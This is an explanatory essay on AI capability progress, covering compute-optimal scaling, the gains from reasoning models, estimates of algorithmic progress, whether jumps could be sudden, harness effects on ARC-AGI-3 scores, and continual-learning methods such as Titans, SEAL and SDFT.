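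where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens of training text, $E$ is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Training takes about $C=6ND$ operations. With $C$ fixed, a larger model leaves less computing power for text, so the second term shrinks while the third grows. The total is lowest when

$$N\propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad D\propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

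In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that as the computing power used for training grows, model size and the amount of training text should grow in roughly equal proportion. With 100 times as much computing power, a developer should therefore train a model 10 times the size on 10 times as much text. OpenAI's earlier guideline put much more of the increase into model size, partly because it was based on experiments with small models. The newer rule is called "Chinchilla scaling", after the model that DeepMind trained with it.

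This is a borderline case of an algorithmic change, because the architecture, objective and learning rule stayed the same. It also had a smaller effect. Ho and colleagues calculate that it cut the computing power needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four in the largest models of the time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the factor at 3.7 for 2023 budgets. They assume that developers had been following the older rule, but it isn't clear how many were.

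Both estimates concern average loss, so they show that a model predicts text better overall, but not which skills improved. If Michaud and colleagues are right that models learn skills roughly in order of how often text requires them, the new rule would have helped models learn more of the rarer skills without changing the order.

### Reasoning models

The record for reasoning models is much better. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 and compared it with GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time. Reinforcement learning had taught o1 to correct mistakes in its reasoning, split hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first one failed. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison describes o1 as an extension of a trick from a 2022 paper, telling a model to "think step by step".

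The table gives percentages for a single attempt at each question. The last column shows how much of GPT-4o's error disappeared, rather than points gained, because a model that starts at 88% can't gain 30 points.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 74.4 | 65.1 | 72% |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 60.3 | 94.8 | 34.5 | 87% |
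| Physics (GPQA Diamond) | 59.5 | 92.8 | 33.3 | 82% |
| Chemistry (GPQA Diamond) | 40.2 | 64.7 | 24.5 | 41% |
| Mathematics with images (MathVista) | 63.8 | 73.9 | 10.1 | 28% |
| University subjects with images (MMMU) | 69.1 | 78.2 | 9.1 | 29% |
| Biology (GPQA Diamond) | 61.6 | 69.2 | 7.6 | 20% |
| Knowledge of 57 subjects (MMLU) | 88.0 | 90.8 | 2.8 | 23% |

Every row improved, and so did 54 of the 57 subjects in MMLU. But the gains were very unequal, even within a single test. On GPQA Diamond, physics gained more than four times as many points as biology, probably because physics questions more often need a long calculation and biology questions more often depend on knowing a fact. The gap between the highest and lowest science scores grew from 21 points for GPT-4o to 28 points for o1.

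In mathematics, the change turned a weakness into a strength. OpenAI writes that GPT-4o averaged 1.8 correct answers out of 15 on the AIME (its table implies slightly fewer) and that o1 averaged 11.1. If that contest was as hard as the following year's, GPT-4o was about 1.3 standard deviations below the mean of Morris and colleagues' human group, and o1 was about 1.4 above it. A single method can evidently remove a serious weakness, but it can also raise the model's score so far above people's that the profile is just as uneven as before.

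Writing improved least. OpenAI asked human trainers to compare anonymous answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1, to difficult open-ended requests. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that they preferred GPT-4o for personal writing. But Scale AI's *First impression OpenAI o1* ranked o1-preview first for two other language skills, following precise instructions and fluency in Spanish.

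o1 also handled some silly questions that its rivals got wrong. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reported that it correctly rejected the ideas that filling a car with helium would make it float away and that 20 pairs of dice could add up to 250. But failures of this kind continued after reasoning was introduced. About a year and a half later, most of the models in Wunderlich's test never chose to drive to the car wash.

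### The method, the practice and the extra thinking

The o1 results combine at least three changes: a new training objective, new practice problems, and more computing power to answer each question. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates their combined effect as an equivalent increase in pre-training. It fits a curve showing how benchmark scores rise with pre-training in one family of models, then uses it to estimate how much pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, the estimate is about nine times what GPT-4o actually had. For other pairs of models and tests, the estimates range from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

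Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models it examined probably used less than 20% more training computation than the models they came from. But they use far more computation when they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning on its extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20.

For these Claude models, Epoch AI finds that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Since the gains multiply, an equal split of a tenfold gain would be about 3.2-fold from each. This estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was just its predecessor with reasoning training added, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed.

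Spending more computation on an older model wasn't enough to match o1. When OpenAI gave GPT-4o 64 attempts at each AIME problem and took the most common answer, its score rose from 9.3% to 13.4%. With one attempt per problem, o1 scored 74.4%.

Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of the new objective from that of the new practice problems, because the company didn't describe the problems. OpenAI also trained another model, starting from o1, specifically to program better. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, GPT-4o had reached the 11th percentile of human competitors, o1 reached the 89th, and the specialised model reached the 93rd. Most of the progress since GPT-4o therefore came before the specialised training. But o1's own training may have included plenty of programming, so this doesn't show that its skill came from training on other subjects.

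Epoch AI also compared reasoning and ordinary models on every benchmark where it had results for both. Reasoning models scored essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, and more than five points higher on most of the rest. The exceptions included a fiction-writing test and GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken. Fiction is hard to score automatically, and GeoBench may depend more on the model's vision. Neither explanation fits every result, since reasoning models did better on another visual test and on a test of open-ended creativity. Benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, so the share of tasks without improvement is probably higher than 10% for work in general.

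Progress became faster after o1. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models had both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models on three of four measures. Those three were Epoch's Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests, all of which lean towards programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without tools, a setting developers hadn't trained for much. In METR's comparison of time horizons, operating a computer also stayed far behind science, mathematics and programming.

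### A few large changes or many small ones

Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms and data improved text prediction between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. Their method assumed steady improvement over time, so it couldn't show which innovations were responsible. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify them through experiments.

In one study, researchers started with a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the computation by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. The separate gains, including the gain from switching away from an LSTM, multiply to 21.7, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient.

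The picture changed when they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. If the avoidable loss falls as $C^{-a}$ with the old method and as $C^{-b}$ with the new one, the new method reduces the computation needed by a factor of

$$f(C)\propto C^{\,1-a/b}$$

When $b$ is larger than $a$, this factor grows with the budget. For example, if $a$ were 80% of $b$, a thousandfold larger budget would roughly quadruple the new method's advantage. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one.

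Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, the gains are as follows. The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Compute-optimal training | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

This seems to strongly support the view that one big change will matter most, but it depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget in the table is about a million times the smallest one the researchers used to fit their curves. The two large changes still made up most of the total when the researchers varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, but the exact factors are sensitive to that difference. The study also covers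 only the period before reasoning models.

Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about 20% of the total. The estimates differ mainly because Ho and colleagues gave the transformer one fixed multiplier, while Gundlach and colleagues let its advantage grow with scale. Neither approach is obviously right for the largest models, since nobody trains an LSTM that big.

Some of the gains that both studies credit to algorithms may have come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the effects of modernising the model and modernising its training text. The first change was from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model with newer components throughout, and the second was from about nine billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to a much larger and more carefully filtered collection. On what they call a naive interpretation, most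 of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from the data.

Beren, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, likewise objects to calling all progress that computing power doesn't explain "algorithmic". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that much of the measured gain might come from better data and much from scaling up a handful of changes. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but they estimate from other research that most older web datasets differ in efficiency by at most a factor of three.

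The distinction matters for spiky profiles because a better data filter helps mainly with the kinds of text it keeps, while a better architecture might help with everything in the training text. If most past progress came from data, developers have already been doing much of the separate work that Ng describes, even when the results looked like general improvement.

### Efficiency and evenness

Making training more efficient has the same effect as adding computing power, so it evens out a model's profile only if more computing power would. Suppose a model is one standard deviation above people at mathematics and one below them at errands, and that ten times as much computing power adds 0.9 to the first and 0.3 to the second. A method that makes training ten times as efficient would move the model to 1.9 and −0.7. Both abilities would improve, but the jaggedness index would rise from 1.0 to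 1.3. To lower the index, a method has to help most where the model is weakest relative to people.

The gain from a method can also differ between tasks, so a figure such as "ten times as efficient" applies only to the test it comes from. Epoch AI found that one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on contest mathematics as on GPQA Diamond, measured in equivalent pre-training. The equivalent gain from o1-preview on personal writing may have been zero.

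*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says that some changes, such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and the ability to handle images, can't really be expressed as gains in efficiency. If a model can't take in images, no amount of extra text will let it read a photographed receipt. One reader disagreed about reinforcement learning, because a smaller model with it can match a larger one without it. That argument works for tests on which the larger model makes some progress. Changes that add a completely new ability are the most likely to fill a gap in a model's abilities, and studies of efficiency would miss them almost entirely.

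### The size of a jump

To judge whether a change was sudden, one needs to know how fast things were already improving. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an older analysis that discusses the game-playing program AlphaZero as recent progress, measures a discontinuity in years of earlier progress. If a record rises by $\Delta$ over a time $t$, and the earlier trend was $r$ per year, the trend alone would have produced $rt$. The size of the discontinuity is then

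$$\frac{\Delta-rt}{r}=\frac{\Delta}{r}-t$$

Epoch's Capabilities Index allows a rough calculation for reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024, has a score of 130 by definition. If o1-preview, released on 12 September, has a score of 135.9, the record rose by 5.9 points in 12 weeks, or 0.23 years.

The result depends mostly on which estimate of the earlier trend is used. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by roughly 3.3 points a year. At that rate, about 0.8 of the 5.9 points would have been expected anyway, and the remaining 5.1 equal about a year and a half of progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives a longer-run trend of about 8 points a year before April 2024. At that rate, 1.8 points would have been expected anyway, and the remaining 4.1 equal only about six months of progress.

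Neither trend is clearly the right one. The first covers little more than a year, and the second relies on estimates from before 2023 that Epoch AI calls highly uncertain. Epoch also revises the index as new results come in. If o1-preview's value were one point lower, the discontinuity would shrink by nearly four months on the first trend and by six weeks on the second.

Either way, the jump was small by historical standards. AI Impacts describes a 2007 jump in computer chess worth a little over five years of progress, and says that jumps of more than about ten years are rare in any technology, with around five verified. However, an index that averages over many skills hides jumps in particular ones. A similar calculation for o1 would give a much larger figure for contest mathematics and zero or less for personal writing.

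### Whether the next change could be sudden

New methods usually start out weak. Machine translation systems were already using attention about three years before the transformer. OpenAI reportedly had a prototype of its reasoning method by November 2023, ten months before it announced o1. Ho and colleagues compared progress in their data before and after various years to see whether the pace had changed. They found a pronounced difference only when they split the data at the start of 2017, and they found no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration.

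Some people, such as Patel on continual learning, expect the next important method to bring gradual progress too. Companies also test ideas on small models before risking a large training run, which spreads the improvement over a longer period.

AI Impacts considers the possibility that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. If nobody has found it yet, finding it could cause a discontinuity in AI progress. If deep learning already is that algorithm, further progress depends mostly on computing power and may be smooth. AI Impacts finds the argument for a discontinuity weak, because people have invented many simple things and few caused large jumps.

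The spikiness of models is a different reason to expect a sudden change. A system can replace a person only once it is good enough at the part of the job it does worst, and by then it will be far better than people at many of the other parts. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere. Similarly, a model that already knows more than any person and works much faster might lack only the ability to learn on the job. Gaining even a mediocre version of that ability could make it extremely capable.

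AI Impacts replies that new technology rarely has to replace a person all at once. People can use it for what it does well and do the rest themselves, as programmers now do with Claude, so much of the benefit arrives before the last weakness is fixed. This is a good reply for jobs that divide easily between a person and a machine, but a weaker one for jobs that need the missing ability at every step, because people can't hand over much until the system has it.

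In one online discussion, a participant estimated about a 10% chance that a breakthrough within a single month would take AI from well below "very powerful" to that level. The same person gave about 40%, with a lot of uncertainty, to the milder possibility that very powerful AI would arrive while a method less than a year old was substantially speeding up progress.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), made a similar estimate in a reply to Byrnes. He saw about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a sudden jump would bring at least two years' worth of overall AI progress. He equated two years of progress with perhaps a 400-fold increase in computing power. He gave only about a 3% chance to the more extreme scenario in which a small team with very little hardware goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under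 two weeks. These are personal judgements, and he expected some of his views to change.

At his conversion rate of 400-fold to two years, o1's roughly tenfold gain was worth about nine months, which is not far from the lower estimate on Epoch's index. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM comes much closer to 400-fold, but only at 2023 budgets. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77-fold at 2017 budgets, and it grew over the next six years as developers spent more.

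Large budgets already exist, so a method discovered now wouldn't have to wait for them. If its advantage grew with scale as the transformer's did, most of the gain could appear in the first full-sized training run. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a method might look unremarkable in small experiments, or even worse than the existing one, so a laboratory could easily test it and drop it.

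## Whether memory and continual learning methods close several gaps at once

People propose continual learning more often than any other single fix, because the lack of it could explain many of a model's other weaknesses. Several research groups have now built methods that attempt it. If it is the missing ability, a model that gains a lasting memory should also get better at tasks that don't look like tests of memory.

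### Why new learning damages old skills

Training a network on new material often makes it worse at things it could already do, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer reports that researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and that it is just as hard to avoid in large language models.

A network with only two parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, shows how learning a new answer can spoil an old one. The network multiplies its two inputs by these parameters and adds the results. Both parameters start at 1, so the input (1, 1) correctly gives 2. The network is then trained to give 3 for the input (1, 0). Only $w_1$ affects that answer, so training raises $w_1$ to 3 and doesn't change $w_2$. The input (1, 1) now gives 4. Both answers would be right if $w_2$ were −1, but training on the new example alone can't change $w_2$, because its input there is 0.

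Training on the old and new examples together would find those values. This is the idea behind replay, one of three common remedies that IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes. Another is to add capacity to the network for each new skill. The third is to limit changes to the parameters that matter most for old skills. Its best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, dates from 2017 and adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

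$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is a parameter's value after the earlier training, $F_i$ estimates how much the old tasks depend on that parameter, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large $\lambda$ protects old skills but makes new ones harder to learn.

*CLaaS* (2026), a paper on learning from use, cites a study in which larger language models forgot more, so making models bigger may not be enough to solve the problem. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting grows with how much an update changes the model. In its own experiments, which taught models one fact after another, some models could no longer answer a question but still showed traces of the fact in the probabilities they gave to possible answers, so the fact was not completely lost.

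Even without forgetting, separate parameters for every user would be expensive. A server normally uses one copy of a model to answer many people at once. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a million personal copies would need 16 petabytes. A cheaper method, the low-rank adapter, keeps each large matrix $W$ the same for everyone and adds a small personal correction:

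$$W_{\text{user}}=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 16, the thin matrices $B$ and $A$ together contain 1/128 as many numbers as $W$. A personal copy would take up about 125 megabytes, but the server would still have to find and apply the right correction for each request.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that rechecking a model after each update is a bigger burden than the computing. Benchmark reports, security reviews and integration tests all apply to one set of parameters, and every update puts them out of date. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, adds that a continually learning model could behave differently for different users. A firm that checked its bookkeeping model in January couldn't assume it still worked the same way in March.

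### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

Notes avoid these problems because they don't change the model's parameters. Managing notes and other context well can greatly improve a score, as GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results from 3 September 2026 show.

In this benchmark, the model has to explore an unfamiliar game, work out the goal and plan its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version. The table gives the scores in percent at each level of reasoning effort.

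| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results in each harness and come from different effort levels. From low effort upwards, the gap between the two harnesses shrinks as effort rises, possibly because a model that thinks longer before each move can work out again some of what the Standard harness discarded.

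OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

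OpenAI trains its models to work with these features, so the Standard harness takes away something they normally have. ARC Prize replies that a shared, minimal harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future human-level AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Both harnesses are reasonable tests, but models should be compared on the same one. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

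Other companies' models also depend on the harness, as Fable 5.2's two scores on this test show. Strands Agents, which develops harness software, claims that its product raised Claude Opus 5's score from the official 30.16% to 99.95%. The company was measuring its own product, so this is much weaker evidence than ARC Prize's tests.

It isn't clear how much the same features help on other tasks. ARC Prize's report covers only ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI writes that it had previously traced a low benchmark score to a harness that dropped reasoning, but it gives no figures for other tasks. The features should help whenever a model has to build on its earlier conclusions over many steps, but they can't do much for a single science question, which has no earlier steps to remember. OpenAI already used both features in ChatGPT and Codex, so adding them can't fix the weaknesses that remain in those products.

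A large gain on one benchmark also has little effect on a broad profile. If ARC-AGI-3 stood for one of ten equally weighted abilities, a gain of 37 points would raise the average by only 3.7. The gain could even make the profile spikier if the model was already ahead of people on that test. People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, but the score depends on how few moves a player needs, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so by that estimate it may already have been above the human average, though its score comes from a different set of games.

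To find out whether the features have a broad effect, someone would have to test the same model with and without them on many kinds of work, such as freelance projects and running a simulated business.

### Memory that changes as the model reads

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, gave language models a memory that is itself a small neural network and keeps learning while the model reads. The model turns each token $x_t$ into a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and the memory $\mathcal M$ should return the value when it receives the key. Its error is

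$$\ell(\mathcal M;x_t)=\lVert \mathcal M(k_t)-v_t\rVert^2$$

and it changes after each token as follows:

$$S_t=\eta_t S_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla\ell(\mathcal M_{t-1};x_t),\qquad \mathcal M_t=(1-\alpha_t)\mathcal M_{t-1}+S_t$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell$ measures how surprising the token is, and $\theta_t$ sets how strongly that surprise changes the memory. The setting $\eta_t$ controls how long earlier surprises continue to affect the memory, and $\alpha_t$ controls how fast old content fades. Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0 and should return 2 for a key of 1. With $\theta_t=0.25$ and the other settings at zero, the first example moves the memory to 1. Repeating the example moves it only to 1.5, because the repeat is less surprising.

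The largest Titans models had 760 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The best versions averaged 52.5% on eight tests of language and common sense, compared with 48.6% for a transformer of the same size. The version that feeds its memory to the attention layers as extra context beat the transformer on all eight. But all eight tests reward good text prediction, so the gains may reflect one improved ability rather than several. Most of the questions are also short, which leaves little for the memory to accumulate. The results show that Titans is a better architecture at this size, but not that it learns from experience.

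Long texts are a better test of the memory. When asked to find a fact hidden in 16,000 tokens, this version of Titans scored 95.2% on the hardest type of question, while three rival designs scored zero. Titans also did well at reasoning over long documents and at forecasting, and roughly matched existing models on DNA. However, *Titans Revisited* (2025) found the results difficult to reproduce because the original researchers hadn't released their code and had left some design choices unclear.

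The memory also doesn't last. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a related design, notes that clearing this kind of memory typically leaves the model with no new knowledge or skill. Titans could therefore help a bookkeeping model read a year of invoices in one session, but by itself it wouldn't make the model better at the job the following week.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, address this with memory that changes at several speeds. They describe the transformer as having only two extremes, since its attention adapts to every token while its feed-forward layers, which hold much of its stored knowledge, stop changing after training. Their prototype, Hope, adds blocks in between. In simplified form, a block that updates every $C$ steps follows the rule

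$$\theta_t=\begin{cases}\theta_{t-1}-\eta\displaystyle\sum_{s=t-C+1}^{t}g_s & \text{if } C \text{ divides } t\\[2ex]\theta_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $g_s$ is the gradient at step $s$ and $\eta$ is the step size. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they learned, while slow blocks keep it longer. The design also lets the model partly recover knowledge that a fast block has lost.

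The researchers tested Hope on an unusually wide range of tasks: learning a new language, recognising new categories, answering questions about new documents, handling long texts, common sense and recall. They call the results promising. IBM reports that Hope was more accurate than a standard transformer on language and common-sense tests. Goodhart thinks the results suggest that spreading updates over several timescales can reduce forgetting, but that they don't resolve the problem.

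### Models that write their own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had models rewrite new material before training on it, much as a student turns a lecture into notes. They call the method SEAL. Given a passage, the model writes a "self-edit" $SE$, such as a list of the passage's implications. A separate program then uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to change the model's parameters:

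$$\theta'=\mathrm{SFT}(\theta,SE)$$

The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers taught the model to write useful self-edits by trying several for each passage and training it to produce more like the one that led to the best answers.

With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, up from 32.7% with no training. Training on the passage itself gave only 33.5%, and training on self-edits the model wrote before practising gave 39.7%, so practice added 7.3 points. When one training run covered 200 passages instead of one, the score was 43.8%, and practice added only 2.8 points.

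They also tested a 1-billion-parameter model on visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, where the self-edits specified how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. The success rate was 72.5%, up from 20% before practice. But they used only eight test puzzles, and had chosen ones that the model could solve with the right settings.

These were different models trained for different purposes, so the results don't show that getting better at one task helps with the other. SEAL also didn't prevent forgetting, as the model's scores on earlier passages gradually fell when new ones arrived. Each trial of a self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds and needed questions with known answers, which would be awkward in a small firm where the owner would have to write a quiz for every correction.

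### Eight methods on the same model

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), from 2026, tries to limit forgetting by keeping each change small. The model acts as its own teacher. One copy sees a worked example, and another learns to give the same answers without seeing it. If $p_T$ is the teacher's probability for an answer $y$ to a question $x$, and $p_\theta$ is the student's, one common measure of the difference is

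$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_y p_T(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_T(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

Training reduces this difference. For example, if the teacher gives "cost of sales" a probability of 70% and "travel" 30%, training moves the student towards those figures, while ordinary fine-tuning would push "cost of sales" towards 100%. The student usually changes less as a result.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares an adapted form of SDFT with seven other methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. In the adapted form, the teacher is the model as it was after the previous round of training. The paper measures both forgetting and transfer. If $R_{i,j}$ is the score on task $j$ after training on the first $i$ of $K$ tasks, then

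$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(R_{K,k}-R_{k,k}),\qquad \text{FWT}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=2}^{K}(R_{k-1,k}-R_{0,k})$$

Backward transfer (BWT) is negative if later training damages earlier skills. Forward transfer (FWT) measures how much earlier training has improved a model at a task it hasn't yet trained on. Forward transfer matters more for the view that a single fix could even out a model's abilities, because a method can prevent all forgetting without improving the model at tasks it wasn't trained on.

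In one experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting values. A method called GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its parameters, gained almost 40% in finance and then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Keeping knowledge in text doesn't prevent forgetting if new instructions can replace old ones.

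SDFT did badly when facts changed. One test used four monthly copies of Wikipedia to teach the model new facts and check whether it kept the ones that hadn't changed. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, did much better on this task, gaining 6.2 points at its best stage. But when the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise, GRPO's accuracy fell because the feedback was too noisy. SDFT reached about 62% on later years, though few were left to test by then.

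The paper concludes that continual learning is not a single capability. Its results are fairly strong evidence that none of these eight methods would close many gaps, but the experiments used small models without extended reasoning, and a future method might combine the strengths of several.

The next table lists the methods. Its last column counts the kinds of task researchers used to test each one. The counts are rough because some tasks overlap.

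| Method | What changes | Model | Clearest gain | Forgetting | Kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider Adapter harness | Context | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9% | Parameters don't change | 1 |
| GEPA | Written instructions | Qwen3-8B | Almost 40% in finance | Lost nearly all of that gain | 5 |
| Titans | Memory during one context | Up to 760 million parameters | Average of language tests from 48.6% to 52.5% | No test of old skills | 5 |
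| Hope | Memory blocks at several speeds | Research prototype | More accurate than a transformer on language tests | Less, but not solved | 7 |
| SEAL | Parameters | 1 and 7 billion parameters | Questions about a new passage from 32.7% to 47.0% | Earlier passages gradually fade | 2, one per model |
| SDFT (adapted) | Parameters | Qwen3-8B | All three subjects at or above their starting scores | Halved the score on unchanged facts | 5 |
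| GRPO | Parameters | Qwen3-8B | 6.2 points on changed facts | Lower accuracy on past company reports | 5 |

Even when a method was tested on several kinds of task, researchers didn't measure the same model's range of abilities before and after adding it. They often trained a separate model for each kind of task, or compared the new design with another small network. To show that a method closes several gaps at once, they would have to give a strong model lasting memory, let it learn one job, and compare its other abilities with people's before and after.

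### Whether long contexts and retraining are enough

Models may not need lasting memory if they can reread everything relevant each time. Patel sets out this argument before disputing it in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026). Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. On this argument, if six months of experience fitted into a model's context, the model could use all of it without changing its parameters.

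This is plausible. Suppose the new bookkeeper reads and hears 5,000 words an hour for 1,000 working hours. That is 5 million words, five times the million-word context that Amodei had in mind, and a good summary would be much shorter. But in a standard transformer, five times as much text needs about 25 times as many comparisons between words.

Patel objects that a store of past activations can't scale because it grows with every new lesson. He also thinks people generalise partly because they compress what they learn, so a model that remembers every invoice might still not learn the rule the invoices follow. Amodei told him that models can perform worse on longer contexts than they trained on.

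The comparison of eight methods also included chains of email tasks in which the model could see everything it had done so far. After training on a stronger model's work, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 60% of one-step tasks, 20% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* attributes this decline partly to the growing history. But if each step had an independent 60% chance of success, only 0.6% of ten-step chains would succeed. The model did better than that, so the decline is weak evidence that long histories were the problem.

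Frequent retraining could cover much of what contexts can't. Fable 5.2 appeared ten weeks after Fable 5.1, so a new tax rule could reach every customer within a few months. Retraining a shared model is a worse way to learn one owner's preferences about large bills, which the firm may not want to share and other firms don't need.

It also works only if developers have something to train on. Patel points out that a thousand agents can practise on identical copies of a code base, but they can't all practise on the real Amazon checkout, and nobody can rerun an election or a court case. For such work, a model would have to generalise well from a few real attempts, not just remember them.

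Patel is surprised that AI companies don't make more use of what happens after release. Around 30% to 50% of their computing power goes to running models for users, but this work currently does little to improve the models. *CLaaS* describes one way to improve a model through use, by updating it from feedback on its work and having it rehearse earlier experiences. However, no publicly known frontier model permanently changes its parameters as people use it.

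Good notes, long contexts and a new model every few months could well be enough for ordinary bookkeeping. The owner can also read a wrong note and delete it, which is much harder with a wrong parameter. Lasting learning seems more necessary for skills that are hard to write down, such as a video editor's sense of what an audience will like.

### World models and structured knowledge

The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the main thing AI models lack is a world model, a system that predicts how a situation will change, especially in response to an action. He proposes that networks learn from video by predicting an abstract description of what happens next instead of every pixel. The best-known evidence is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while he was its chief AI scientist. Researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings.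 Robot arms using it picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in new places 65% to 80% of the time. The result is impressive for so little robot data, but it covers one kind of ability and doesn't show that the same training would help with legal work.

*A Community-Driven Vision for a New Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), by Vinay Chaudhri and colleagues, proposes a large shared store of verified facts that programs can reason with, and compares it to Cyc, a project from 1984. Its evidence is that language models have gaps in their knowledge and that narrower resources, such as the word database WordNet, have been useful. However, missing facts probably didn't cause failures like the car-wash one, so a better store of facts would be unlikely to prevent them.

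Language models can also build simple world models themselves. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation during the games to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In another harness, where it could write and run code, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. It did both without being given a separate world-model component. But these games have fixed rules and clear goals, and a kitchen is much harder to describe so compactly.
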